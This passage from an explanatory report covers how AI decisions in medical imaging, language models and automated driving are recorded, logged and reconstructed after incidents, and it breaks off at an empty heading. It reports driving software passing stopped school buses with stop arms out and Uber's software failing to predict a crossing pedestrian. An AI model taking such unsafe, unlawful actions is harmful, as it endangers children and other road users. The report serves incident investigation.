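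IHE's AIR profile sets rules for storing and displaying such results. It requires an explicit entry when a model checks for a finding and does not detect it, so readers can tell a negative result from a failed run. The 2022 text lists how algorithms should encode their confidence in a result as a question, with the answer "Don't know", so a hospital could follow the profile and still lose the 0.42 confidence score.

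IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) is a separate profile for recording the clinician's response. It provides codes for results that someone accepted, modified, rejected, added, could not assess or did not assess, and it records the name of the person responsible and the time. Rejected results disappear from the ordinary clinical view, but authorised users can still retrieve them. The audit log records a rejection as "Instances-deleted" even if the archive has only hidden the result, so an investigator who took the log literally might stop looking for evidence that still exists.

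AIRA has two gaps that matter for tracing a diagnosis. When a hospital uses it to monitor performance, any finding that nobody marks as incorrect counts as accepted, so "accepted" may mean only that nobody objected. The template also has no field for the reason for a rejection, and its rules do not allow anyone to add one. In 2022, IHE had noted that comment fields might be necessary to capture a radiologist's rationale. Until such a field exists, the reason has to go into the written report or a local database.

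Outside the image archive, many newer systems exchange data through FHIR, a standard from the organisation HL7 that divides health records into units called resources. Two of these are useful for tracing. Provenance describes who or what produced a piece of data, when, and from which sources. AuditEvent describes something that happened in a system, such as a user opening a record. For the invented X-ray, a Provenance resource could link the finding to the model and the image. An AuditEvent could show that the radiologist's account opened the result at 10:14, but neither resource would prove that the radiologist read it.

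HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide that went to ballot for trial use in January 2026, explains how to apply these resources to AI. After the ballot, HL7 made a label mandatory on any resource that AI has influenced and added a way to record how certain an inference was. The guide does not yet support version 2, HL7's older messaging standard, which the Royal College of Radiologists describes as the main way of connecting radiology information systems in many deployments. An AI label could easily get lost when a result passes through these older connections.

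Progress with the imaging profiles has been slow. Thirteen vendors tested AIR between 2022 and 2025, according to a tracker from IHE's radiology committee. The committee hoped to finalise AIR in 2025 but did not. AIRA grew out of a 2024 test event in Trieste with nine organisations, according to Kammerer (2025), and in February 2026 the committee still considered it too new to move forward. A profile for logging events across a radiology department has stalled, and the committee noted in November 2024 that someone would need to be interested enough to update it.

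Hospitals may not have switched these features on, even where tests between vendors succeeded. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers structured reports but still accepts secondary captures, and *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that image viewers do not uniformly support structured AI results. Some hospitals use PDFs and external portals to work around poor connections between systems, and *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (2026) warns that these workarounds cause errors and lose metadata. In many hospitals, the record of the invented case might therefore be only a marked-up image and a line of text.

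The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI programme collects AI results and radiologists' reports, which allows comparison across many cases. However, it accepts only reports with "final" status (Bialecki, 2024, *Assess AI Ingest Specification Designed Document v3*). Its data can therefore show how often radiologists' final reports disagreed with the AI results, but not how often radiologists changed their minds after seeing those results.

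### What a language model adds

When a language model drafts a report or answers a doctor's question, the software may add standing instructions, notes from the patient's file and passages from medical guidelines to what the doctor wrote. An investigator therefore needs the full prompt, in the order the model received it. If the record holds only the doctor's question, nobody can tell whether the model ignored an allergy or the software never passed it on. HL7 now has a format for prompts that is separate from the model card, which describes the model in general.

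If the system searches for documents, the record should include the passages it retrieved and their versions, since a guideline may change while its web address stays the same. The record should also include the sampling settings, which control the randomness of the output, although these alone do not guarantee that a rerun will produce the same output.

A supplier can update a hosted model without changing the product name, so the hospital should store any version code returned with each answer. The code may not reflect every change, so the hospital could also run the same 50 invented cases through the model every night and keep the answers. A sudden shift in those answers would suggest an update, even an unannounced one. Because answers also vary by chance, the hospital would need to run each case several times to learn how much variation is normal. The test would not identify what had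 changed, but an investigator could use it to work out which answers came before the shift and which after.

Many medical systems put links to sources beside their answers. If a model recommends an antibiotic and links to a guideline, a doctor can check that the guideline exists and supports the recommendation. If the log also records that the system retrieved the guideline passage before the model wrote its answer, the model could have used that passage. But the model may have relied on a different passage, or it may have learned the recommendation in training and would have given it anyway. In either case, the recommendation may well be right and the guideline is a plausible explanation for it, but the guideline did not determine what the model recommended.

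In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (2026), Alu and Oluwadare argue that existing systems typically attach evidence after the reasoning is done. They propose a system that would restrict the model to verified sources and log the inputs, the retrieved evidence and each step of inference. They have not built it, and it is unclear how anyone would stop a language model from drawing on its training. The logged "inference steps" might also just be more text from the same model.

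A model that retrieves evidence can still make claims the evidence does not support. Mastari (2026), in *Auditable medical AI in surgery*, cites an evaluation on breast cancer decisions in which retrieval alone did not reduce unjustified inferences, but adding rules about what the model could assert from the available evidence did reduce unsupported claims. Mastari, who heads a company that develops specifications for such systems, wants the log to include refusals and their causes, such as the system finding no suitable source. This would help an investigator tell whether the model lacked evidence or failed to use the evidence it had.

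### Adverse-event reports and who investigates

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain adverse events involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Individual clinicians and patients may report them too. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to AI devices. More than half concerned just two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor. Basic facts were missing more often than for medical devices in general:

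| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

An investigator cannot match an event to a software version without a date, so nearly a third of these reports would be of little use in a case like the 0.42. But because so many of the reports come from two products, the gaps may reflect how those products' users and makers report more than anything about AI.

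The categories are also crude. About 91% of the reports described a "malfunction", and both reports classed as deaths described deaths that were, by their own account, unrelated to the device. International codes for device problems have 27 top-level categories, one of which covers all software problems, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). At that level, a crashed program and a badly chosen threshold would get the same code.

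Many errors go unreported. The invented hospital's software followed its settings, so the staff might not think of the missed tumour as a device problem. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found reported adverse events for 5.2% of cleared AI devices, a lower rate than for other devices cleared by the same route. This may mean that AI devices are safer, or that their errors are harder to notice. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it without anyone filing a report.

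Manufacturers usually investigate errors involving their own products. In January 2019, a HeartFlow analysis, which assesses blood flow to the heart, came back negative for a patient who later developed serious chest pain. A CT scan then showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to one of its analysts, not the software. That may well be correct, but the company was judging its own product. To check its conclusion, an outsider would need to know what the software had shown the analyst and what the analyst had changed. Babic and colleagues call for independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files the report.

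The United States has no medical counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of manufacturers and regulators. England set up a body in 2023 to investigate patient-safety incidents without assigning blame, but it covers all of healthcare and investigates only a few cases. The hospital and the supplier investigate most AI-related incidents themselves, and both may have a stake in the findings.

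### Retention, privacy and tampering

A hospital may discover a missed tumour years after the scan, so it should keep the AI record at least as long as the images. The text fields need little storage, about one gigabyte a year for 100,000 scans at 10 kilobytes each. Keeping the old model working is harder, because it may depend on software and hardware that the supplier no longer maintains. If the model is a hosted language model, the hospital usually has no copy and depends on the supplier to preserve the old version.

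The record also contains sensitive information about patients and staff. A prompt may include pages of clinical notes, and an access log shows which employee opened which file. Mastari proposes logging model versions, thresholds and sources without patient data in clear text. The log could identify the patient only by a random reference number, with the link to the patient kept in the hospital's protected records. Hashing the patient's number would be less secure, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. But an investigator eventually needs the notes themselves, so the hospital still has to store them, with tighter control over access.

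To expose tampering, Mastari recommends linking the log entries with hashes. The software computes a code for each entry from its content and the code of the entry before it:

code of entry *n* = hash(content of entry *n*, code of entry *n* − 1)

If someone later changes the threshold in entry 500 from 0.50 to 0.35, the codes for that entry and every later one no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log could recompute all of those codes. Depositing the latest code with an outside party every day would reveal this, because the recomputed codes would not match the deposited ones. Mastari treats outside time-stamping as optional, but it seems close to essential when the hospital or supplier that keeps the log may be at fault.

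The chain protects only what the software wrote, so it cannot correct an entry that was false from the start or reveal a warning the software never logged. An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the log with a separate record, such as the archive's list of every scan sent to the AI platform.

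## Reconstructing a driving incident from its records

After a driving incident, an investigator has to combine several records into one sequence of events and work out who or what acted at each step. The records may be in the car, on the manufacturer's servers, at a remote assistance centre and on a shop's security camera, and each covers only part of what happened.

### From the scene to a timeline

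The investigator first preserves the data. A wrecked car may be scrapped within weeks, and its computer may overwrite files as soon as someone switches it on. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to ask their insurer to hold the car until someone has found out what happened. He knows of an insurer that sold a wreck whose parts ended up all over North America. The engineer Philip Koopman adds that nobody should touch the car's computer and that the owner needs a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the evidence and when. The investigator should also write at once to the manufacturer and to anyone with a camera nearby, since many cameras record over old video within days.

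Next, the investigator copies the storage and works on the copy. A write blocker, a device that lets data out of a memory chip but not in, prevents the copying from changing the original. Experts on both sides can compare hashes to confirm that they are reading the same file. A match does not show that the file was complete when copied, so the investigator also looks for gaps in the numbering of entries, files marked for deletion and a second copy elsewhere. Reading the file may be harder than copying it. Koopman describes a memory card behind the dashboard of Tesla cars that can hold data going back to the day of purchase, but in a proprietary format that makes extraction very laborious.

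Each recorder also has its own clock. In the invented crash, suppose the car's log records the van's impact at 14:03:22.4 and the van's dashboard camera records it at 14:05:10.1. The camera is 107.7 seconds ahead, so the investigator subtracts that from all its times. The investigator can then check the correction against a second event that both devices recorded. If the car's log has braking starting 1.4 seconds before the impact, the camera should show the brake lights coming on at the same point. If it shows them coming on 1.8 seconds before the impact, one clock may be running at the wrong speed or the camera may have dropped some frames.

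A car and a remote assistance centre have no camera in common, but both can log the messages between them. Suppose the car sends a message at *t*1 by its own clock, the centre receives it at *t*2 and replies at *t*3 by the centre's clock, and the car receives the reply at *t*4. A standard estimate of how far the centre's clock is ahead of the car's is:

offset = [(*t*2 − *t*1) + (*t*3 − *t*4)] / 2

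The estimate is exact only if both messages take equally long. Otherwise, it is wrong by half the difference between the two delays. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on answers from seven US companies, lists delays for one of them, Motional, as 300 milliseconds from vehicle to agent and 80 milliseconds from agent to vehicle. With those delays, the estimate would be off by 110 milliseconds. That error would matter if an agent's warning and the car's braking came a tenth of a second apart, but it hardly matters when checking whether an agent answered several seconds before a car moved off.

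Cameras near a crash can show things that the car's own sensors missed. In January 2026 a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a nine-year-old who was crossing a street in Santa Monica, California, and caused minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from a school's surveillance camera as well as the car's cameras. The child got out of the last car in a queue and ran into the road between that car and the SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). A camera with a different view could help establish how long the child was in the road before the Waymo car could have detected them, which the car's own video cannot show.

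With the times aligned, the investigator can put all the recorded events on one timeline and mark each point where a person or a component could have acted differently. For each point, the timeline should give the information and options available at that moment, and the output. The invented crash has at least three such points: the perception software added a pedestrian to the object list, the planning software selected hard braking, and the van's driver chose a following distance. The timeline shows the order of these events, but only a rerun or a simulation can show whether a different choice would have prevented the crash.

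### Austin, 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, while children were getting on. The bus had stopped in the right westbound lane of a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop and stay stopped. The Waymo car was coming the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

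| What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|
| The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did | Driving software |
| Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it | Human drivers |
| The Waymo car sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" | Driving software |
| Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car | Human driver |
| An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No" | Remote assistance agent |
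| The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out | Driving software, after the answer |
| The car behind it followed | Human driver |

In remote assistance, a person somewhere else gives the vehicle information or advice while the software keeps driving. Here the software had stopped correctly and moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer, so the decisive step happened outside the driving software. An engineer with only the car's motion, object list and planned path would see it stop, wait and then drive past a bus, and might spend weeks looking for a fault in perception or planning.

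The software still contributed, because it accepted the answer. Waymo told Markey's office that its system can reject an agent's suggestion, but it did not reject this one, although the signals were on and it was a clear day. To judge whether it should have, an investigator would need to know what the software had calculated before it sent the prompt. If it had put the probability of active signals at 95%, a single "No" should probably not have been enough to set the car moving. At 50%, it had little basis for overruling a person, and the investigator would need to find out why it could not recognise flashing lights on a school bus.

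The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, since it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. The first would suggest that the agent had a poor view of the bus, and the second that the lights or stop arms were hard to see on the screen. The agent might also have seen four other cars drive past and assumed that the bus was not loading. The one-word answer doesn't show which explanation is right, so investigators have to see what was on the agent's screen and interview the agent.

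The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised two other possible causes, a delayed connection and an agent without a US driving licence. Neither seems very likely given the office's figures. The bus's signals were on for much longer than the average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds that Waymo gave for its US agents, although an average does not rule out a frozen picture. The Waymo agents who need only a foreign licence work overseas, and this agent was in Michigan.

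A trace of an incident like this should therefore include the remote exchange as well as the driving data. It needs the exact prompt, the images on the agent's screen, the time each message left and arrived, the answers the agent could choose from, and any rule that let the software overrule the agent. Much of this is at the assistance centre, so a recorder in the car would miss it. It also helps to know how often agents answer such prompts and how often they get them wrong, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their vehicles need help.

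The bus had several outside cameras, including some on its stop arms. Video from outside the car can show that the signals were on and that six vehicles went past, but only Waymo's records of the exchange could show the prompt and the answer. Even the car's position needs checking against the original evidence. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes the car as stopped behind the bus, where it would have had a different view of the lights and stop arms.

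### A recall for a different fault

Waymo had already recalled its software a month earlier, on 10 December 2025, because its vehicles were passing stopped school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, had opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

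Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a chain of causes in the driving software, which has features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way. Neither the old features nor the new prediction method looks dangerous on its own, which may be why testing missed the combination.

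The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, and police issued no citation. In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in such events and identified the cause. Waymo installed a correction on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

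The correction stops the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus. It would not help when an agent gives a wrong answer, and the Austin incident happened eight weeks after Waymo finished installing it. Investigators should trace each incident separately because similar incidents can have different causes. To a school district, the October and January incidents would look the same, with a Waymo car passing a stopped bus, but their known causes differ. Some of the later incidents may have had a third cause.

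Austin's school district told NHTSA it had recorded 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after the remedy and that it would look for their causes.

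Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the remedy, but this is weaker evidence against the remedy than it sounds, because most of the school weeks came after it too. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before 17 November, and about 24 school weeks followed before the summer. At a constant weekly rate, nearly three-quarters of that school year's incidents would have come after the remedy. If the actual share was 55%, for example, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. The remedy clearly didn't end the incidents, but outsiders can't calculate how much it helped because the total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post summarising the agency's filing.

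Waymo says it has greatly improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March. But a citation requires somebody to notice the violation, and schools are closed for much of the summer. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while in Atlanta somebody has to witness the violation. A count from Waymo's own logs of how often its cars stopped for school buses and how often they passed them would be much better evidence than a count of citations.

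The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It has added an incident from 25 March 2026 to the investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, and was still investigating in November. Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. Waymo and the school district are both parties to the investigation, so Waymo helps establish the facts about its own agent and software. The NTSB can recommend changes but not order them.

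### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver assistance system that can steer and control speed but needs a person to supervise it constantly. McGee dropped a phone, bent down to find it, and drove through a stop sign and across a T-junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h). The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

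The car recorded what its cameras had detected and sent this "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers straight after the crash. The servers confirmed receipt, and the car then automatically marked its own copy for deletion, as was standard. Thadani and Siddiqui trace both copies over the next five years in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company probably took deliberate steps to delete the copy on the servers.

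The other copy was nearly lost too. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's screen computer and its Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre. A technician retrieved some files and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot, had never been switched on during the visit. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data that day. An expert for the plaintiffs explained that switching the computer on starts automatic processes, including software updates, that could have overwritten the snapshot.

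For years, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired an outside expert, known online as greentheonly, who had recovered data from damaged Teslas before. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but the expert objected, and the two sides eventually agreed on terms for access. In October 2024, working from a forensic copy, the expert found the snapshot data within minutes, and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with the engineer's testimony about a deletion.

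The recovered data showed that the software had detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet (35 metres), but had still planned a path straight through the parked Tahoe. This could not have been learned from McGee or the wreck. At 100 km/h, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop from that speed, so full braking at the first detection would not quite have prevented the impact, but it would have reduced the speed to around 24 km/h.

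Tesla's lawyer said this evidence showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The two claims are compatible, since an attentive driver could have stopped and the car gave no warning. The data could not establish whether a warning would have made McGee look up in time, or whether Tesla should have designed the system to give one.

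Another record showed how often Autopilot had locked out the driver, McGee, for repeatedly ignoring its warnings to pay attention. Tesla called each lockout a "strikeout". McGee had 23 in three months, including one on the drive that ended in the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. This supports Tesla's case that McGee was a reckless driver who ignored warnings. But a driver could clear a strikeout by shifting into park and back into drive, so the record also supports the plaintiffs' case that the lockout was too weak.

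In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. In a motion filed later that month, Tesla (2025) argues mainly that McGee alone caused the crash. McGee was speeding with a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and admitted that paying attention would have prevented the collision. Tesla also says that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided a crash at that speed, and that its design met or exceeded industry standards.

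Tesla argues that the dispute over the data was irrelevant because how a company handles files after a crash has no bearing on whether the car's design was defective. It adds that the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed that the relevant data had survived and was valuable. Tesla also points out that the judge, Beth Bloom, rejected the accusation of bad faith before the trial and found that the plaintiffs' case had not suffered. Tesla says the plaintiffs' lawyers still told the jury about a cover-up. Bloom did find too little evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but she ordered the company to pay the cost of recovering it.

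Tesla is right that a deleted file doesn't prove a design defect. But the judge's finding about prejudice depended on a recovery that came more than five years after the crash and could easily have failed. If it had, the jury would have decided the case without knowing that the software had detected a pedestrian. The dispute may also have affected the size of the award. One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press that the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up, and Tesla cites that remark as a reason for a new trial.

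In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She said the evidence more than supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. A business coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce also filed a brief supporting Tesla. The chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

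Outsiders may now find such data harder to recover. The expert told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened its controls and that extracting the data from a similar crash today would be impossible. The new UN rules on the DSSAD would not help, because they do not cover driver assistance.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The most detailed public account of an automated car's last seconds before a fatal crash comes from a company that was still testing its system. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, the agency's list of completed cases, includes a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car hit a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car was an Uber vehicle with a safety driver behind the wheel, and the pedestrian died. The NTSB's final report, from November 2019, sets out how the software labelled the pedestrian and predicted her path while the car approached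 at about 44 mph (71 km/h):

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser sensor) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
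| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car had detected her in good time, but whenever its label for her changed, the prediction software stopped using her earlier positions and so could not calculate that she was moving sideways. It treated an object labelled "other" as standing still, and once it had tracked a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it predicted that the object would follow its lane. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, more than the width of two lanes. The sensors had recorded this movement, but none of the predictions included someone crossing the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

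The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking so that the system could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over. The delay was meant to prevent unnecessary braking for false alarms, the kind of braking that happens in the invented crash. After the delay, Uber's design allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The safety driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

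Engineers can use this log to distinguish faults that would look identical from outside. It shows that the sensors detected the person in the dark, while a bystander's video of the car failing to brake might make it seem that they had not. The log also identifies three design choices: discarding the tracking history, leaving out pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and delaying the brakes. It does not explain why the label kept changing. To find out, engineers would need to test the classifier on the recorded sensor data.

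The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road because of a mobile phone as the probable cause, not the software. It established this from the camera inside the car and records of a video-streaming service. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. The software log alone would have supported a narrower conclusion. Uber supplied the vehicle data, and without its cooperation the sequence of labels would probably have remained unknown.

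### Cruise, October 2023

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of an automated car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, later found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which led the car to pull over instead of staying where it was.

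Cruise had the complete video by the next day, when its staff met officials from several agencies. According to a January 2024 review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, also commissioned by Cruise, the staff intended to play the full video and rely on it to show what had happened. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly, and the staff did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

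Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Regulators had to rely on the company to choose what to show and describe, though nobody had to recover a missing file as they did in the Tesla case. If the law had required Cruise to submit the original recording with its first report, officials could have watched the car move off again.

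## Rerunning a decision with changed inputs

In the invented crash, suppose the log shows that the car's software added a phantom pedestrian to its object list 0.1 seconds before the car braked. The phantom may have caused the braking, but so may a marked crossing, a shadow on the road or a van close behind, all of which the software had also registered before the car braked. To test whether the phantom was necessary, an engineer can rerun the same software on the recorded sensor data with the pedestrian deleted from the list. If the car no longer brakes, the braking depended on the phantom. If it still brakes, something else was enough to cause it.

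This counterfactual test works only if the software brakes again when the engineer changes nothing, so the work starts with a plain replay.

### Replaying the decision unchanged

In a plain replay, the engineer runs the same version of the system on the same input with the same settings, and compares the new output with the recorded one. In the invented X-ray example, the replay should return 0.87. If it returns 0.79, something differs from the day of the diagnosis, perhaps the cropping or the model version. Until the engineer finds that difference, any test with a changed image would mix its effect with the effect of changing the image. If the supplier has retired the old version, a rerun shows only what the newer version does with the image.

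A language model's output varies between runs by design, because the software usually picks randomly among the possible tokens. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, makes the picks repeatable. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero makes the software always take the most probable token. *The Token Not Taken*, a 2026 paper on randomness in AI agents, points out that a seed controls only the variation from random picks, not differences in the arithmetic.

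Those differences can be large. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports sending a language model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

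The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 for 1,000 + 4 + 4 if it adds from the left, because it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add up long lists of numbers, and the order can change. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how a tiny difference can change an answer. In one run, a model gave the next word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there.

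Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests a server processes together). For one model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the combinations was about 9 percentage points on a small set of competition problems and about 1 point on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation.

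They attribute the changing order to parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, and its evidence is fairly convincing. Repeating the same multiplication on the same chip gave the identical result every time. The company says the order changes mainly because the batch size varies with the number of other people using the server. An auditor who runs a model alone on one machine may therefore get the same answer every time but still fail to reproduce the answer a doctor got from a busy server.

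When the company switched to software that adds in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar system, which also accepts a seed for each request. *DiFR* (2025) notes that an auditor can then check an output by rerunning the model once and looking for an exact match, if the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same. But the operator must already have been using such software when the incident happened, and it slows every ordinary request.

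An image classifier is usually easier to replay because it produces a score instead of building an answer token by token. Rounding might change the 0.87 score in the sixth decimal place, which would matter only if the score were almost exactly at the threshold.

Driving simulators can be much less repeatable. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), Amini, Naseri and Nejati started the same simulated scene twice, and the car hit a bicycle in one run and missed it in the other. Across five combinations of simulator and driving software, between 1% and 74% of tests passed on some runs and failed on others. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that collisions and a heavy load on the computer made runs of the CARLA simulator diverge more. In *Efficient and Effective Generation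 of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), a main source of variation was the driving software, Baidu's Apollo. Simulated road users who react to the car can amplify these differences, since a small shift in the car's path may change what another driver does, which changes what the car does next.

### Measuring the noise

Before attributing a difference in output to a changed input, the engineer needs to know how much the output varies when the inputs stay the same. Amini and colleagues offer two measures of this variation. The first is the gap between the highest and lowest values over repeated runs. If the car's closest distance to a bicycle ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 metres in replays with unchanged inputs, a distance of 1.3 metres after a change is weak evidence of an effect, while 3 metres is strong evidence. The second is whether the verdict changes between runs, for example from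 a crash to a near miss.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the engineer has to compare rates. Suppose the simulated car brakes in 14 of 20 plain replays and in 9 of 20 runs without the phantom pedestrian. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. If the counts were 70 of 100 and 45 of 100, chance would produce the gap less than once in a thousand times. A single changed run in which the car doesn't brake would be almost no evidence that the phantom pedestrian caused the braking, because the car also fails to brake in 30% of the plain replays. Reusing the same random numbers in both sets of runs, as Mahale did for language models, can reduce the number of runs needed.

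Repeating a run only deals with random variation. A simulator may give the same wrong result every time, for example because it models wet brakes badly. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes giving more weight to results on which different simulators agree. This helps unless the simulators share a mistake.

Engineers can also cut a long recording down to the parts needed to reproduce a failure. In delta debugging, software repeatedly removes pieces of an input, restoring any piece whose removal stops the failure, until every remaining piece is needed. If the system is noisy, a failure that occurs by chance could make the software discard a piece that mattered. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, therefore compare repeated runs statistically. In their tests on a lift-control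 system and a small mobile robot, the shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. If the same holds for cars, shortening a recording would make it easier to inspect and replay.

### Necessary and sufficient reasons

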